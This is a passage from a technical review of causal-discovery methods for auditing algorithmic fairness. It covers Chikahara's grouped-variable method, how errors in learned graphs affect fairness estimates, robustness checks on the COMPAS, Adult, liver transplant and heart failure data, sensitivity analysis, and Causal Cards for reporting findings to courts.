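Testing groups of variables instead of single variables takes fewer tests because there are fewer pairs. Forty-five variables form 990 pairs, but 15 groups of three form only 105. The number of sets to hold fixed also falls if each group has few neighbours. A single test can combine evidence from several columns, which may help it detect a weak association. The drawback with categorical data is that holding just one group of three yes-or-no columns fixed divides the records into eight parts.

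The analyst has to choose groups so that the arrows between them do not form a cycle. Putting schooling and salary in one group and occupation in another would break this rule, because schooling affects occupation and occupation affects salary.

The group graph does not show which variables inside a group affect one another, so the arrows between groups are harder to interpret. Suppose race affects postal code, age affects home ownership, and postal code and ownership are unrelated. If a housing group contains both postal code and ownership, the graph is race → housing ← age. In an ordinary graph of this shape, conditioning on housing would make race and age dependent. Here they stay independent, because they affect separate, unrelated variables. Similarly, if race affects only postal code and a loan depends only on ownership, the graph would contain the chain race → housing → loan even though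 race does not affect the loan through housing.

CLOC therefore labels each trio of connected groups by whether fixing the middle group separates the outer two, connects them, or leaves them separate. Further marks record exceptions on longer paths. Chikahara adapts the rule for possible parent sets to these labels. Two groups without an edge between them can both be parents of X's group if the trio has the third label. If the parents do not block every non-causal path, the method adds other groups to the adjustment set. When it cannot determine which to add, it splits the groups responsible into single variables and learns the graph again.

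Training then penalises the largest difference in the distribution of Ŷ across the adjustment sets, again using weights. This gives approximate interventional fairness and can allow for admissible variables if needed. The method also assumes faithfulness between groups. It cannot separate variables within a group, so a redlining variable and a justified one should always be in different groups.

Chikahara first used 5,000 simulated records with groups of three variables. On linear data with 15 variables, the method cut unfairness from 0.259 to 0.060 compared with an unconstrained model, and raised the error by 23%. With 45 variables, it cut unfairness from 0.081 to 0.020 and raised the error by 21%. Chikahara measured unfairness as a distance between distributions, so these figures are not comparable with those in the earlier papers.

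On real data, the method reduced AUC from 0.874 to 0.829 on Adult, from 0.762 to 0.760 on a German credit dataset, and from 0.697 to 0.660 on the Open University records. It had the lowest average unfairness of the practical methods on all three, measured on graphs that other researchers had drawn. The penalty or the training procedure must account for at least part of this advantage, because every group in the Open University records contained a single column, so grouping cannot explain the result there. The German data also had little grouping, with only one group of two columns besides the protected attributes.

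A bad choice of groups removed much of the method's benefit. When Chikahara deliberately chose groups whose arrows formed a cycle, unfairness was 0.072 with 15 variables and 0.041 with 30, compared with 0.071 and 0.034 when the protected attributes were left out. With 45 variables, the method still did better than leaving them out, at 0.027 against 0.035.

### When the learned graph is wrong

A missing edge, unlike an undirected one, does not show the developer that anything is uncertain. Suppose postal code and income both affect disability, and disability's true effect on loans is therefore 0.10. If a weak test wrongly deletes the edge between disability and income, the possible parent sets are the empty set, sport alone, or postal code alone. The range becomes 0.14 to 0.32, which looks more informative because it is narrower than before, but it excludes the true effect. If another error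 made both sport and postal code definite parents, the auditor would get a single figure of 0.14 and no warning.

Chikahara measured the damage by running three of the methods with the true CPDAG and then with a learned one. The table shows average unfairness on the linear data:

| Method | 15 variables, true CPDAG | 15 variables, learned | 45 variables, true CPDAG | 45 variables, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
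| No constraint | – | 0.259 | – | 0.081 |
| Constraint from the 2024 paper by Zuo and colleagues | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.018 | 0.040 |
| Worst case over parent sets | 0.019 | 0.069 | 0.010 | 0.052 |
| Worst case over groups | 0.021 | 0.060 | 0.013 | 0.020 |

Grouping has no clear advantage with the true CPDAG, but it does best with a learned one, at both 15 and 45 variables. Its lead is larger with 45 variables, and with 15 the differences between methods are small compared with the variation between datasets. These results fit the idea that the group graph is easier to learn, although the three methods also used different discovery algorithms.

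A fairness constraint can make a model less fair. On denser linear graphs over 15 groups, the 2024 method by Zuo and colleagues produced unfairness of 0.302, about five times the 0.061 of a model with no constraint. Chikahara attributes this to undirected edges at X, which violate the condition for computing D. Using the true CPDAG reduced unfairness only to 0.108, so better discovery would not have solved the problem. A developer who sees undirected edges at X should therefore not use the method's formula as if the effect were determined, and should compare any constrained model with one that leaves X out.

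## Testing whether the finding survives a change of method

In simulations, researchers can compare a learned graph with the true one, but the true graph behind real records is unknown. An auditor can instead change the algorithm, its settings or the columns, and see whether the finding changes too. Several studies have done this with court, census and hospital records.

### Reoffending in the COMPAS data

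Binkytė and colleagues looked at whether defendants committed a violent offence within two years, rather than the COMPAS risk score. The gap between white and non-white defendants was 0.125. They treated age and sex as redlining variables and prior offences as a justified mediator, and counted any path through prior offences as justified.

The estimates of the total effect of race ranged from 0.050 to 0.125. The highest comes from graphs in which race has no confounders, so the total effect equals the unadjusted gap between racial groups. The lowest comes from a graph in which age and sex are both confounders.

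The effect through redlining variables changed even more. With PC, it was 0.096 when the edges ran from race to both age and sex. Reversing only the edge between race and age changed it to −0.064, which would mean discrimination in favour of non-white defendants. Binkytė and colleagues call this a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison changes sign when another variable is held fixed.

However, the auditor should not accept either figure, because race does not cause age or sex. Race causes at least one of them in all three graphs that fit PC's result, since arrows from both into race would form a collider that PC's tests had ruled out. The auditor must therefore reject all three graphs, along with PC's assumption that the data have no selection and no hidden common causes. Police arrest patterns could explain the edges linking race to age and sex, as described earlier. Of the four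 methods, only FCI, which allows for selection, returned a graph in which race causes neither. That graph gives a total effect of 0.050 and no redlining effect.

The methods also disagreed about whether there is a direct edge from race to reoffending. PC and FCI included one, but GES and the Suppes-Bayes network did not. A weak direct association could explain the difference between PC and GES, since GES requires a stronger association to add an edge than PC's test does at the 1% level.

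Maasch and colleagues studied a similar outcome, any reoffending within two years, which occurred among 51% of 3,696 Black defendants and 39% of 2,454 white defendants. They ran LD3, PC and LDECC at three significance levels. The significance level is the chance of wrongly detecting an association between unrelated variables in a single test, so a higher level keeps more edges.

| Method | Level | Parents found, besides race | Is race a parent? | Direct effect, percentage points |
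|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD3 | 0.5% | Age, prior offences, sex, charge degree | No | 0.3 |
| LD3 | 1% | The same, plus juvenile misdemeanours | Yes | 0.7 |
| LD3 | 5% | The same, plus juvenile felonies | Yes | 0.5 |
| PC | 0.5% | Prior offences | Yes | 5.8 |
| PC | 1% | Prior offences | Yes | 5.9 |
| PC | 5% | Age, prior offences, sex | Yes | 0.4 |
| LDECC | 0.5% | Age, prior offences | No | 1.2 |
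| LDECC | 1% | Age, prior offences, sex | Yes | 0.6 |
| LDECC | 5% | Age, sex | Yes | 8.2 |

The effect is at most 1.2 points and not statistically significant whenever the list of parents includes both age and prior offences, but at least 5.8 points and highly significant whenever either is missing. The choice of algorithm matters here only because it determines whether the analyst holds both variables fixed. Both probably belong in the list, since LD3 found them at every level and leaving either out changes the estimate so much.

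LD3's result on whether race is a parent differed between the 0.5% and 1% significance levels, although its estimate of the effect hardly changed. The estimate can average out gaps that the test detects, and small groups make the test unreliable. An auditor should therefore report the estimate and its confidence interval alongside the yes-or-no result.

### The COMPAS risk score

The results are much more consistent for the risk score itself, which runs from 1 to 10. Black defendants averaged 5.37 and white defendants 3.74, a gap of 1.63 points.

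| Method | Level | Parents found, besides race | Direct effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LD3 | 0.5% and 1% | Age, prior offences, charge degree, juvenile felonies | about 0.69 |
| LD3 | 5% | The same, plus sex and juvenile misdemeanours | 0.66 |
| PC | All three | Age, prior offences | 0.71 |
| LDECC | 0.5% and 1% | Age, prior offences | 0.71 |
| LDECC | 5% | Charge degree | 1.56 |

Race was a parent of the score in all nine runs. Only the estimate from LDECC at the 5% level stands out. That run left out both age and prior offences, so it attributed almost the whole gap to race.

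The score's developer has said that the score directly uses prior criminal history and juvenile delinquency, among other factors, so the auditor has a few true edges to check. LD3 found a juvenile record among the score's parents at every level, while PC and LDECC never did. This makes LD3's list more believable, although holding juvenile felonies fixed changed the estimated effect by only about 0.02 points.

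Agreement among the three methods does not prove that the software used race. All three used the same columns, and the phrase "among other factors" suggests that some of the score's inputs are missing from those columns. If the missing inputs are related to race, every method will report a direct effect.

### Income in the Adult data

The Adult results show that the same algorithm can give different answers to different teams. Three studies looked for a direct edge from sex to income:

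| Study | PC | GES | FCI | Suppes-Bayes network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – |
| Binkytė and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| Zanna and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Unresolved | – |

Zhang and colleagues ran PC at the 1% level with sex and age in the first time tier, as did Binkytė and colleagues. But Zhang and colleagues used 11 columns and reduced each to two values, while Binkytė and colleagues used seven columns. Coarse coding can create false edges, and Zhang and colleagues found a direct effect of only 0.025, so their coding could account for it.

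The studies also used different numbers of records. The Adult dataset has 48,842 records, split into a training file of 32,561 and a test file of 16,281. Binkytė and colleagues used 32,561 records. Zhang and colleagues report 65,123, which is exactly the total with the test file counted twice. If that is what happened, their tests treated repeated records as new evidence. An auditor should check for duplicates before running any algorithm.

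The indirect results are harder to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues found an effect of 0.175 through marital status. With PC and FCI, Binkytė and colleagues found a redlining effect anywhere from −0.003 to 0.184, depending on the direction of the edge between sex and age. They counted age as a redlining variable, so an arrow from sex to age adds a forbidden path. That arrow is not believable, but ruling it out does not settle the matter:

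| Graph, with no arrow from sex to age | Redlining effect | Justified effect |
|---|---|---|
| PC and FCI | −0.003 | 0.132 |
| GES | 0.119 | 0 |

The two effects add up to about 0.13 in the first row and 0.12 in the second, so the graphs differ mainly in how they divide a similar total. PC and FCI include an arrow from sex to education, and Binkytė and colleagues treat education as a justified mediator. GES omits this arrow, so its whole indirect effect goes through marital status.

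Zhang and colleagues count a path from sex through education and marital status to income as redlining because it includes marital status, while Binkytė and colleagues count it as justified because it includes education. An auditor who compared only the headline figures, 0.175 and −0.003, might blame the algorithms for a difference that comes partly from the legal rule used to classify such paths.

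Zanna and colleagues found further disagreement about race. GES returned no directed path from race to income. FCI returned only one fully directed path from any of the four attributes they examined, from marital status to income. They distinguish absent paths from unresolved ones, because an algorithm's failure to direct an edge is not evidence that the effect is missing.

### Sex and liver transplants

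Maasch and colleagues also examined whether sex affects who receives a donor liver in the United States. They had records of 21,101 adults from 2017–2019 and 22,807 from 2020–2022, with 16 covariates measured when each patient joined the waiting list. Here too, some true edges are known and can be checked, because the allocation policy uses medical urgency (which doctors measured with a score called MELD), age, region and whether a patient has an approved exception.

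| Period and level | LD3: effect (criteria found) | PC: effect (criteria found) | LDECC: effect (criteria found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019, 1% | 3.3 (4 of 4) | 4.6 (0 of 4) | 4.9 (0 of 4) |
| 2017–2019, 5% | 2.5 (4 of 4) | 4.9 (0 of 4) | 4.8 (1 of 4) |
| 2020–2022, 1% | 3.2 (4 of 4) | 3.7 (2 of 4) | 3.2 (3 of 4) |
| 2020–2022, 5% | 3.2 (4 of 4) | 2.8 (3 of 4) | 3.2 (1 of 4) |

The effects are in percentage points. Every run found a direct edge from sex to receiving a transplant, and every estimate was statistically significant. In one run, PC found no parents other than sex, so its estimate of 4.9 is the unadjusted gap.

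LD3 did best on these four criteria, but it returned blood type in only one of its four runs, even though the policy considers whether an organ is compatible with the patient. PC returned blood type in three. LD3 also listed ethnicity and education as parents in every run, and payment method in the later period. Maasch and colleagues see these results as signs of possible discrimination that deserve further study. The variables could also be proxies for factors missing from the data, such as how quickly a patient can reach a hospital.

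PC returned several arrows that cannot be right, including weight → sex, height → sex and blood type → age. LDECC identified some variables measured before the transplant as effects of it. Giving the methods the time order of the variables would have prevented most of these errors, so they reflect problems with the setup as well as the methods. They still show that the tests or the assumptions failed somewhere in the graph.

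LD3's main assumption, that the records include every parent of the decision, is also doubtful. The data contain each patient's MELD score at listing, but patients' conditions can change while they wait. If men's and women's scores change differently, an effect of sex that passes through later scores will look direct. The consistent result across 12 runs is good evidence of a gap that the listing records cannot explain, but not that a surgeon or an allocation rule treats women differently.

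LD3 was far faster in these audits. For COMPAS, PC and LDECC took 46 times as long on average and ran at least 11.7 times as many tests. For liver transplants, LD3 took about a tenth of a second, and the gap was wider:

| Compared with LD3 | Times as long | Times as many tests |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 2,295 to 5,870 | 479 to 1,021 |
| LDECC | 197 to 5,774 | 42 to 985 |

These ratios matter more when an auditor repeats the analysis than when they run it once. PC's slowest run still finished in under nine minutes, but a hundred repetitions would take PC between 6 and 15 hours, compared with about ten seconds for LD3.

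### Heart failure: a small sample and one expert

In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) compared learned graphs with one drawn by a medical expert. They used records of 299 heart failure patients, with gender as X and death as Y. The expert's graph joins 27 of the 78 possible pairs of variables.

| Method | Edges returned | Edges the expert also drew | Share of the expert's edges found |
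|---|---|---|---|
| PC and FCI | 11 | 7 | 26% |
| GES | 7 | 6 | 22% |
| LiNGAM | 13 | 10 | 37% |

Between 64% and 86% of the edges these methods returned matched the expert's graph, compared with about 35% for pairs chosen at random. The algorithms therefore found some real structure, but they missed most of the edges the expert drew. The scoring ignored direction, so the results do not show whether any edges pointed the right way.

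Nagesh and colleagues then estimated the effect of gender on death with the expert's graph and with FCI's graph. The direct effect was −6.88 percentage points with the expert's graph and +3.17 with FCI's, and the indirect effect changed from −4.48 to +5.03. Both effects changed sign, but the estimates from the expert's graph had standard deviations above 39 points. If these standard deviations measure sampling error, a 95% interval for the direct effect would run from about −85 to +71 points, so the estimates are compatible with no effect and with no reversal.

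The sample is too small to reliably detect effects of this size. If half the patients were women and a third of all patients died, a simple comparison at the 1% significance level would have only an even chance of detecting a 14-point gap in death rates between women and men. A missing edge in a learned graph is therefore weak evidence that two variables are unrelated.

The expert's graph is not a firm standard either. One person drew it after the data had been collected, with help from the medical literature, and it contains cycles. When an algorithm and the expert disagree, either could be wrong. Having a second expert draw a graph independently, without seeing the data, would at least show how much experts differ.

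The clearest result is that, with FCI's graph, every covariate except ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) changed from a mediator to a confounder. Conditions such as diabetes do not cause a person's gender, so this classification is suspect whatever the sample size. Selection could again partly explain the result, because every patient in the data already had heart failure.

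### Changing the settings and resampling

The easiest of the several checks these audits suggest is to repeat the search at several significance levels, such as the three that Maasch and colleagues used for COMPAS. An auditor using PC would then have seen that the estimate for reoffending was unstable, because it fell from 5.9 points at the 1% level to 0.4 at the 5% level.

A result that stays the same across significance levels can still be wrong. PC returned the same two parents of the COMPAS score at every level and missed the juvenile record each time. Changing the level also can't correct for a missing column or a poor choice of categories. The Adult results suggest repeating the search with different columns and categories as well.

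Resampling shows how much a graph depends on which people happened to be in the data. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) use the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the original records with replacement. They run a discovery algorithm on each dataset, with constraints from prior knowledge, and compute fairness measures for the resulting graphs. This gives confidence bounds that include uncertainty about the graph. They summarise that uncertainty with normalised entropy, which is 0 when one result always occurs and 1 when all possible results are equally common.

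Valério and colleagues found well-known biases in the COMPAS and Adult data with high confidence, even with few constraints. That confidence accounts for sampling variation but not for errors that affect every resample, such as a parent of the decision missing from the records. So an edge appearing in 96 of 100 graphs doesn't mean it has a 96% chance of being real.

The bootstrap can also add false edges, because it repeats some records and the independence tests treat the copies as separate observations. Even when two variables are unrelated, the original sample contains some chance association, and resampling adds about as much again, so the variance of a standard test statistic doubles. A test at the 1% level then finds an association about 7% of the time. Drawing half the records without replacement avoids this problem but makes real effects harder to detect.

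Another check is to simulate data from the learned graph and compare it with the real records. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* did this for its three algorithms, using graphs with random weights as a baseline. The comparison can reveal a poor fit, but it cannot distinguish between graphs in the same equivalence class.

### Comparing algorithms

Auditors should choose algorithms that make different assumptions. PC and GES both assume no hidden common causes, so their agreement is little evidence about whether such causes exist. Adding FCI makes the test stronger because FCI allows for hidden common causes. LD3 and LDECC work differently, but in the COMPAS audit they used the same chi-squared test on the same small groups, so they could miss the same weak associations.

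Two local searches around X can also both return the false neighbours described earlier, and so include the same nonexistent edge, although Loranchet and Assaad expect such errors to be rare.

Counting votes across algorithms is risky because most of them can miss the same effect. In the Alzheimer's study described earlier, Nagesh and colleagues also ran four conventional algorithms on 100 simulated records. They estimated the true effect of sex on the test score, which runs through brain volume, at −0.572. PC, NOTEARS and DAGMA all returned graphs with no path from sex to the score, so a majority vote would have found no effect.

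Only GES kept the true path. It gave a total effect of −0.843, but its correct verdict was partly luck. GES found nine routes from sex to the score, and their absolute effects added up to about seven times the true effect. The effect along the true path had the wrong sign, and the total was negative only because the other routes outweighed it. An auditor who compared only the total effect would have missed this.

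When algorithms disagree, it is more useful to find the edge responsible than to average the results. For reoffending in the COMPAS data, the results differ because the algorithms disagree about whether age and prior offences are parents of reoffending. A lawyer or criminologist can judge that without knowing anything about the algorithms. When several directions remain possible, the auditor can remove graphs with impossible arrows and then report a range, as described in the previous section.

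### Edges known to be true or impossible

Official documents often reveal a few parents of the decision, as they did for COMPAS and liver transplants. The auditor should write these down before running the search and count how many each method finds. The auditor should also list arrows that cannot exist, such as weight → sex.

Running the search twice helps. The first run should leave out the time order so that arrows pointing backward in time can appear, which is a sign that something is wrong. An auditor who includes the time order from the start will never see that sign. The second run should include it to keep these known errors out of the final graph.

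The check is most informative about edges similar to the known ones. A method may find that MELD affects who gets a liver, because that effect is strong, and still miss a small effect of sex. To test this, the auditor can plant an effect in a copy of the records by changing randomly chosen decisions until the gap between the groups is, say, 5 percentage points within each combination of values of the decision's other parents. If the method misses the planted effect, its failure to find one in the original records is weak evidence that there is none.

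A perfect score on known edges does not show that the list of parents is complete. LD3 found all four transplant criteria in every run, but this could not show whether later MELD scores were missing.

### Separate data for discovery and estimation

Using the same records to find an edge and to measure its effect tends to exaggerate the effect. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of men and women among 1,000 applicants, approves about half of them, and favours men by 5 percentage points. A test at the 1% level detects the gap only if the gap in the sample is at least 8 points, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases, the average estimate is about 10 points, twice the true effect.

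If the auditor uses half the records for discovery and the other half for estimation, the average estimate is the correct 5 points. But the chance of finding the edge drops from 16% to 7%, and the estimate is less precise. A lender may still discriminate by 5 points when the algorithm finds no edge from X to Y. One remedy is to estimate the direct effect on the second half whether or not the first half produced that edge.

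The result of a single split also depends on chance, so the auditor should repeat the analysis with several random splits and report how much the results vary. Splitting cannot correct for a missing parent or selection bias, because both halves have the same problem. Duplicate records make the halves less separate than they appear. If the Adult data include the test file twice, many people will be in both halves.

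### Sensitivity to hidden confounding

The remaining check asks how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change the finding. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives upper and lower bounds on direct, indirect and spurious effects when the analyst assumes a limit on hidden confounding. For the direct effect on group x₀, the upper bound is

highest possible P(Y(x₁, M(x₀)) = 1 | x₀) − P(Y = 1 | x₀).

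The upper and lower bounds are the natural direct effect within the group, with its first term set to the highest and lowest values the assumed limit allows.

In the original loan example, the two terms for Black applicants are 38.8% and 28.8% if there is no hidden confounding. Suppose the assumed limit on hidden confounding allows the first term to range from 33% to 45%. The direct effect is then between about 4 and 16 points, which is still positive but may be below the legal threshold of 5 points.

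A simpler calculation often gives a useful first answer. If an unrecorded yes-or-no factor changes the decision by the same amount for everyone, the false effect it creates equals that amount times the difference in how common the factor is between otherwise similar members of the two groups.

| Finding | Estimated direct effect | A hidden factor that could explain all of it |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS risk score | 0.7 points | Adds 2 points and is 35 percentage points more common among Black defendants |
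| Liver transplants, LD3 | 3.2 percentage points | Changes the chance of a transplant by 20 points and differs by 16 points between men and women |

When LDECC left out age and prior offences, the effect of race on the COMPAS score rose by about 0.85 points. An unrecorded factor with as much influence as those two variables together could therefore account for the remaining 0.7 points. That is a lot of influence, but such a factor is possible because the software's inputs are undisclosed.

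Sensitivity analysis cannot show whether a hidden cause exists or how strong it is. The auditor has to choose a limit on its strength and defend that choice with knowledge from outside the data. An analysis of confounding also leaves out other problems, such as selection and poor measurement. *The Fragility of Fairness* examined several kinds of bias, alone and in combination, for common fairness metrics on 14 datasets and found that even minor biases could overturn an assessment. Those metrics compare rates between groups and do not measure causal effects, but a causal audit of the same records is subject to the same biases.

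### What to tell a court or regulator

Zanna and colleagues propose a document called a Causal Card to accompany a fairness finding. It has six parts. For the COMPAS risk score, it could look like this:

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting and claim | Among 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, race affects the risk score by a route outside the recorded variables |
| Causal graph | Parents of the score, learned from records with LD3, PC and LDECC at three significance levels |
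| Assumptions and omissions | The records include every input to the score that is related to race; the developer has not confirmed this. They cover only people who were arrested |
| Stability | Race is a parent in all nine runs. The effect is 0.66 to 0.71 points in eight of them and 1.56 in the other, which left out age and prior offences |
| Status of the claim | Stable across methods, but sensitive to unrecorded inputs |
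| Response | Obtain the full list of inputs before deciding whether the software used race |

Robustness applies to individual claims, not to the whole graph. In the same COMPAS records, the direct effect on the risk score is stable, but the effect on reoffending depends on which variables the analyst holds fixed.

A report to a court should also include enough detail for an opposing expert to repeat the work: the exact outcome, the columns and their coding, the treatment of missing and duplicate records, the time order, the software and every setting. It should say which mediators the auditor considers justified and which rule decides mixed paths, because these are legal judgements and do not come from an algorithm. It should state how many records remain in the smallest groups and the smallest effect the tests could have detected.

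Above all, the auditor should disclose every run. An analyst who showed only one of the nine runs on reoffending could have reported a direct effect of 0.3 points or 8.2 points. Writing down the main method and the checks before seeing the results makes such selective reporting harder.

Zanna and colleagues distinguish reporting that an analysis identified no path from race under a particular specification from claiming that race has no causal effect. A missing edge supports only the first statement. They also argue that a failure to establish unfairness should not be used to certify that a system is fair, and that "unresolved" can be the most accurate finding.

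A court still has to decide what to do with an unresolved finding. Zanna and colleagues suggest considering how serious and reversible the possible harm is, and they note that uncertainty about serious discrimination may justify precautions. They have not tested whether Causal Cards change what auditors or officials do, and they give no general rule for deciding which alternative graphs are plausible enough to include. They warn that an organisation may play down uncertainty when it wants approval for a system and emphasise it when it wants to postpone repairs. A regulator can limit this by deciding, before the audit begins, which checks are required and how to respond to an unresolved result.
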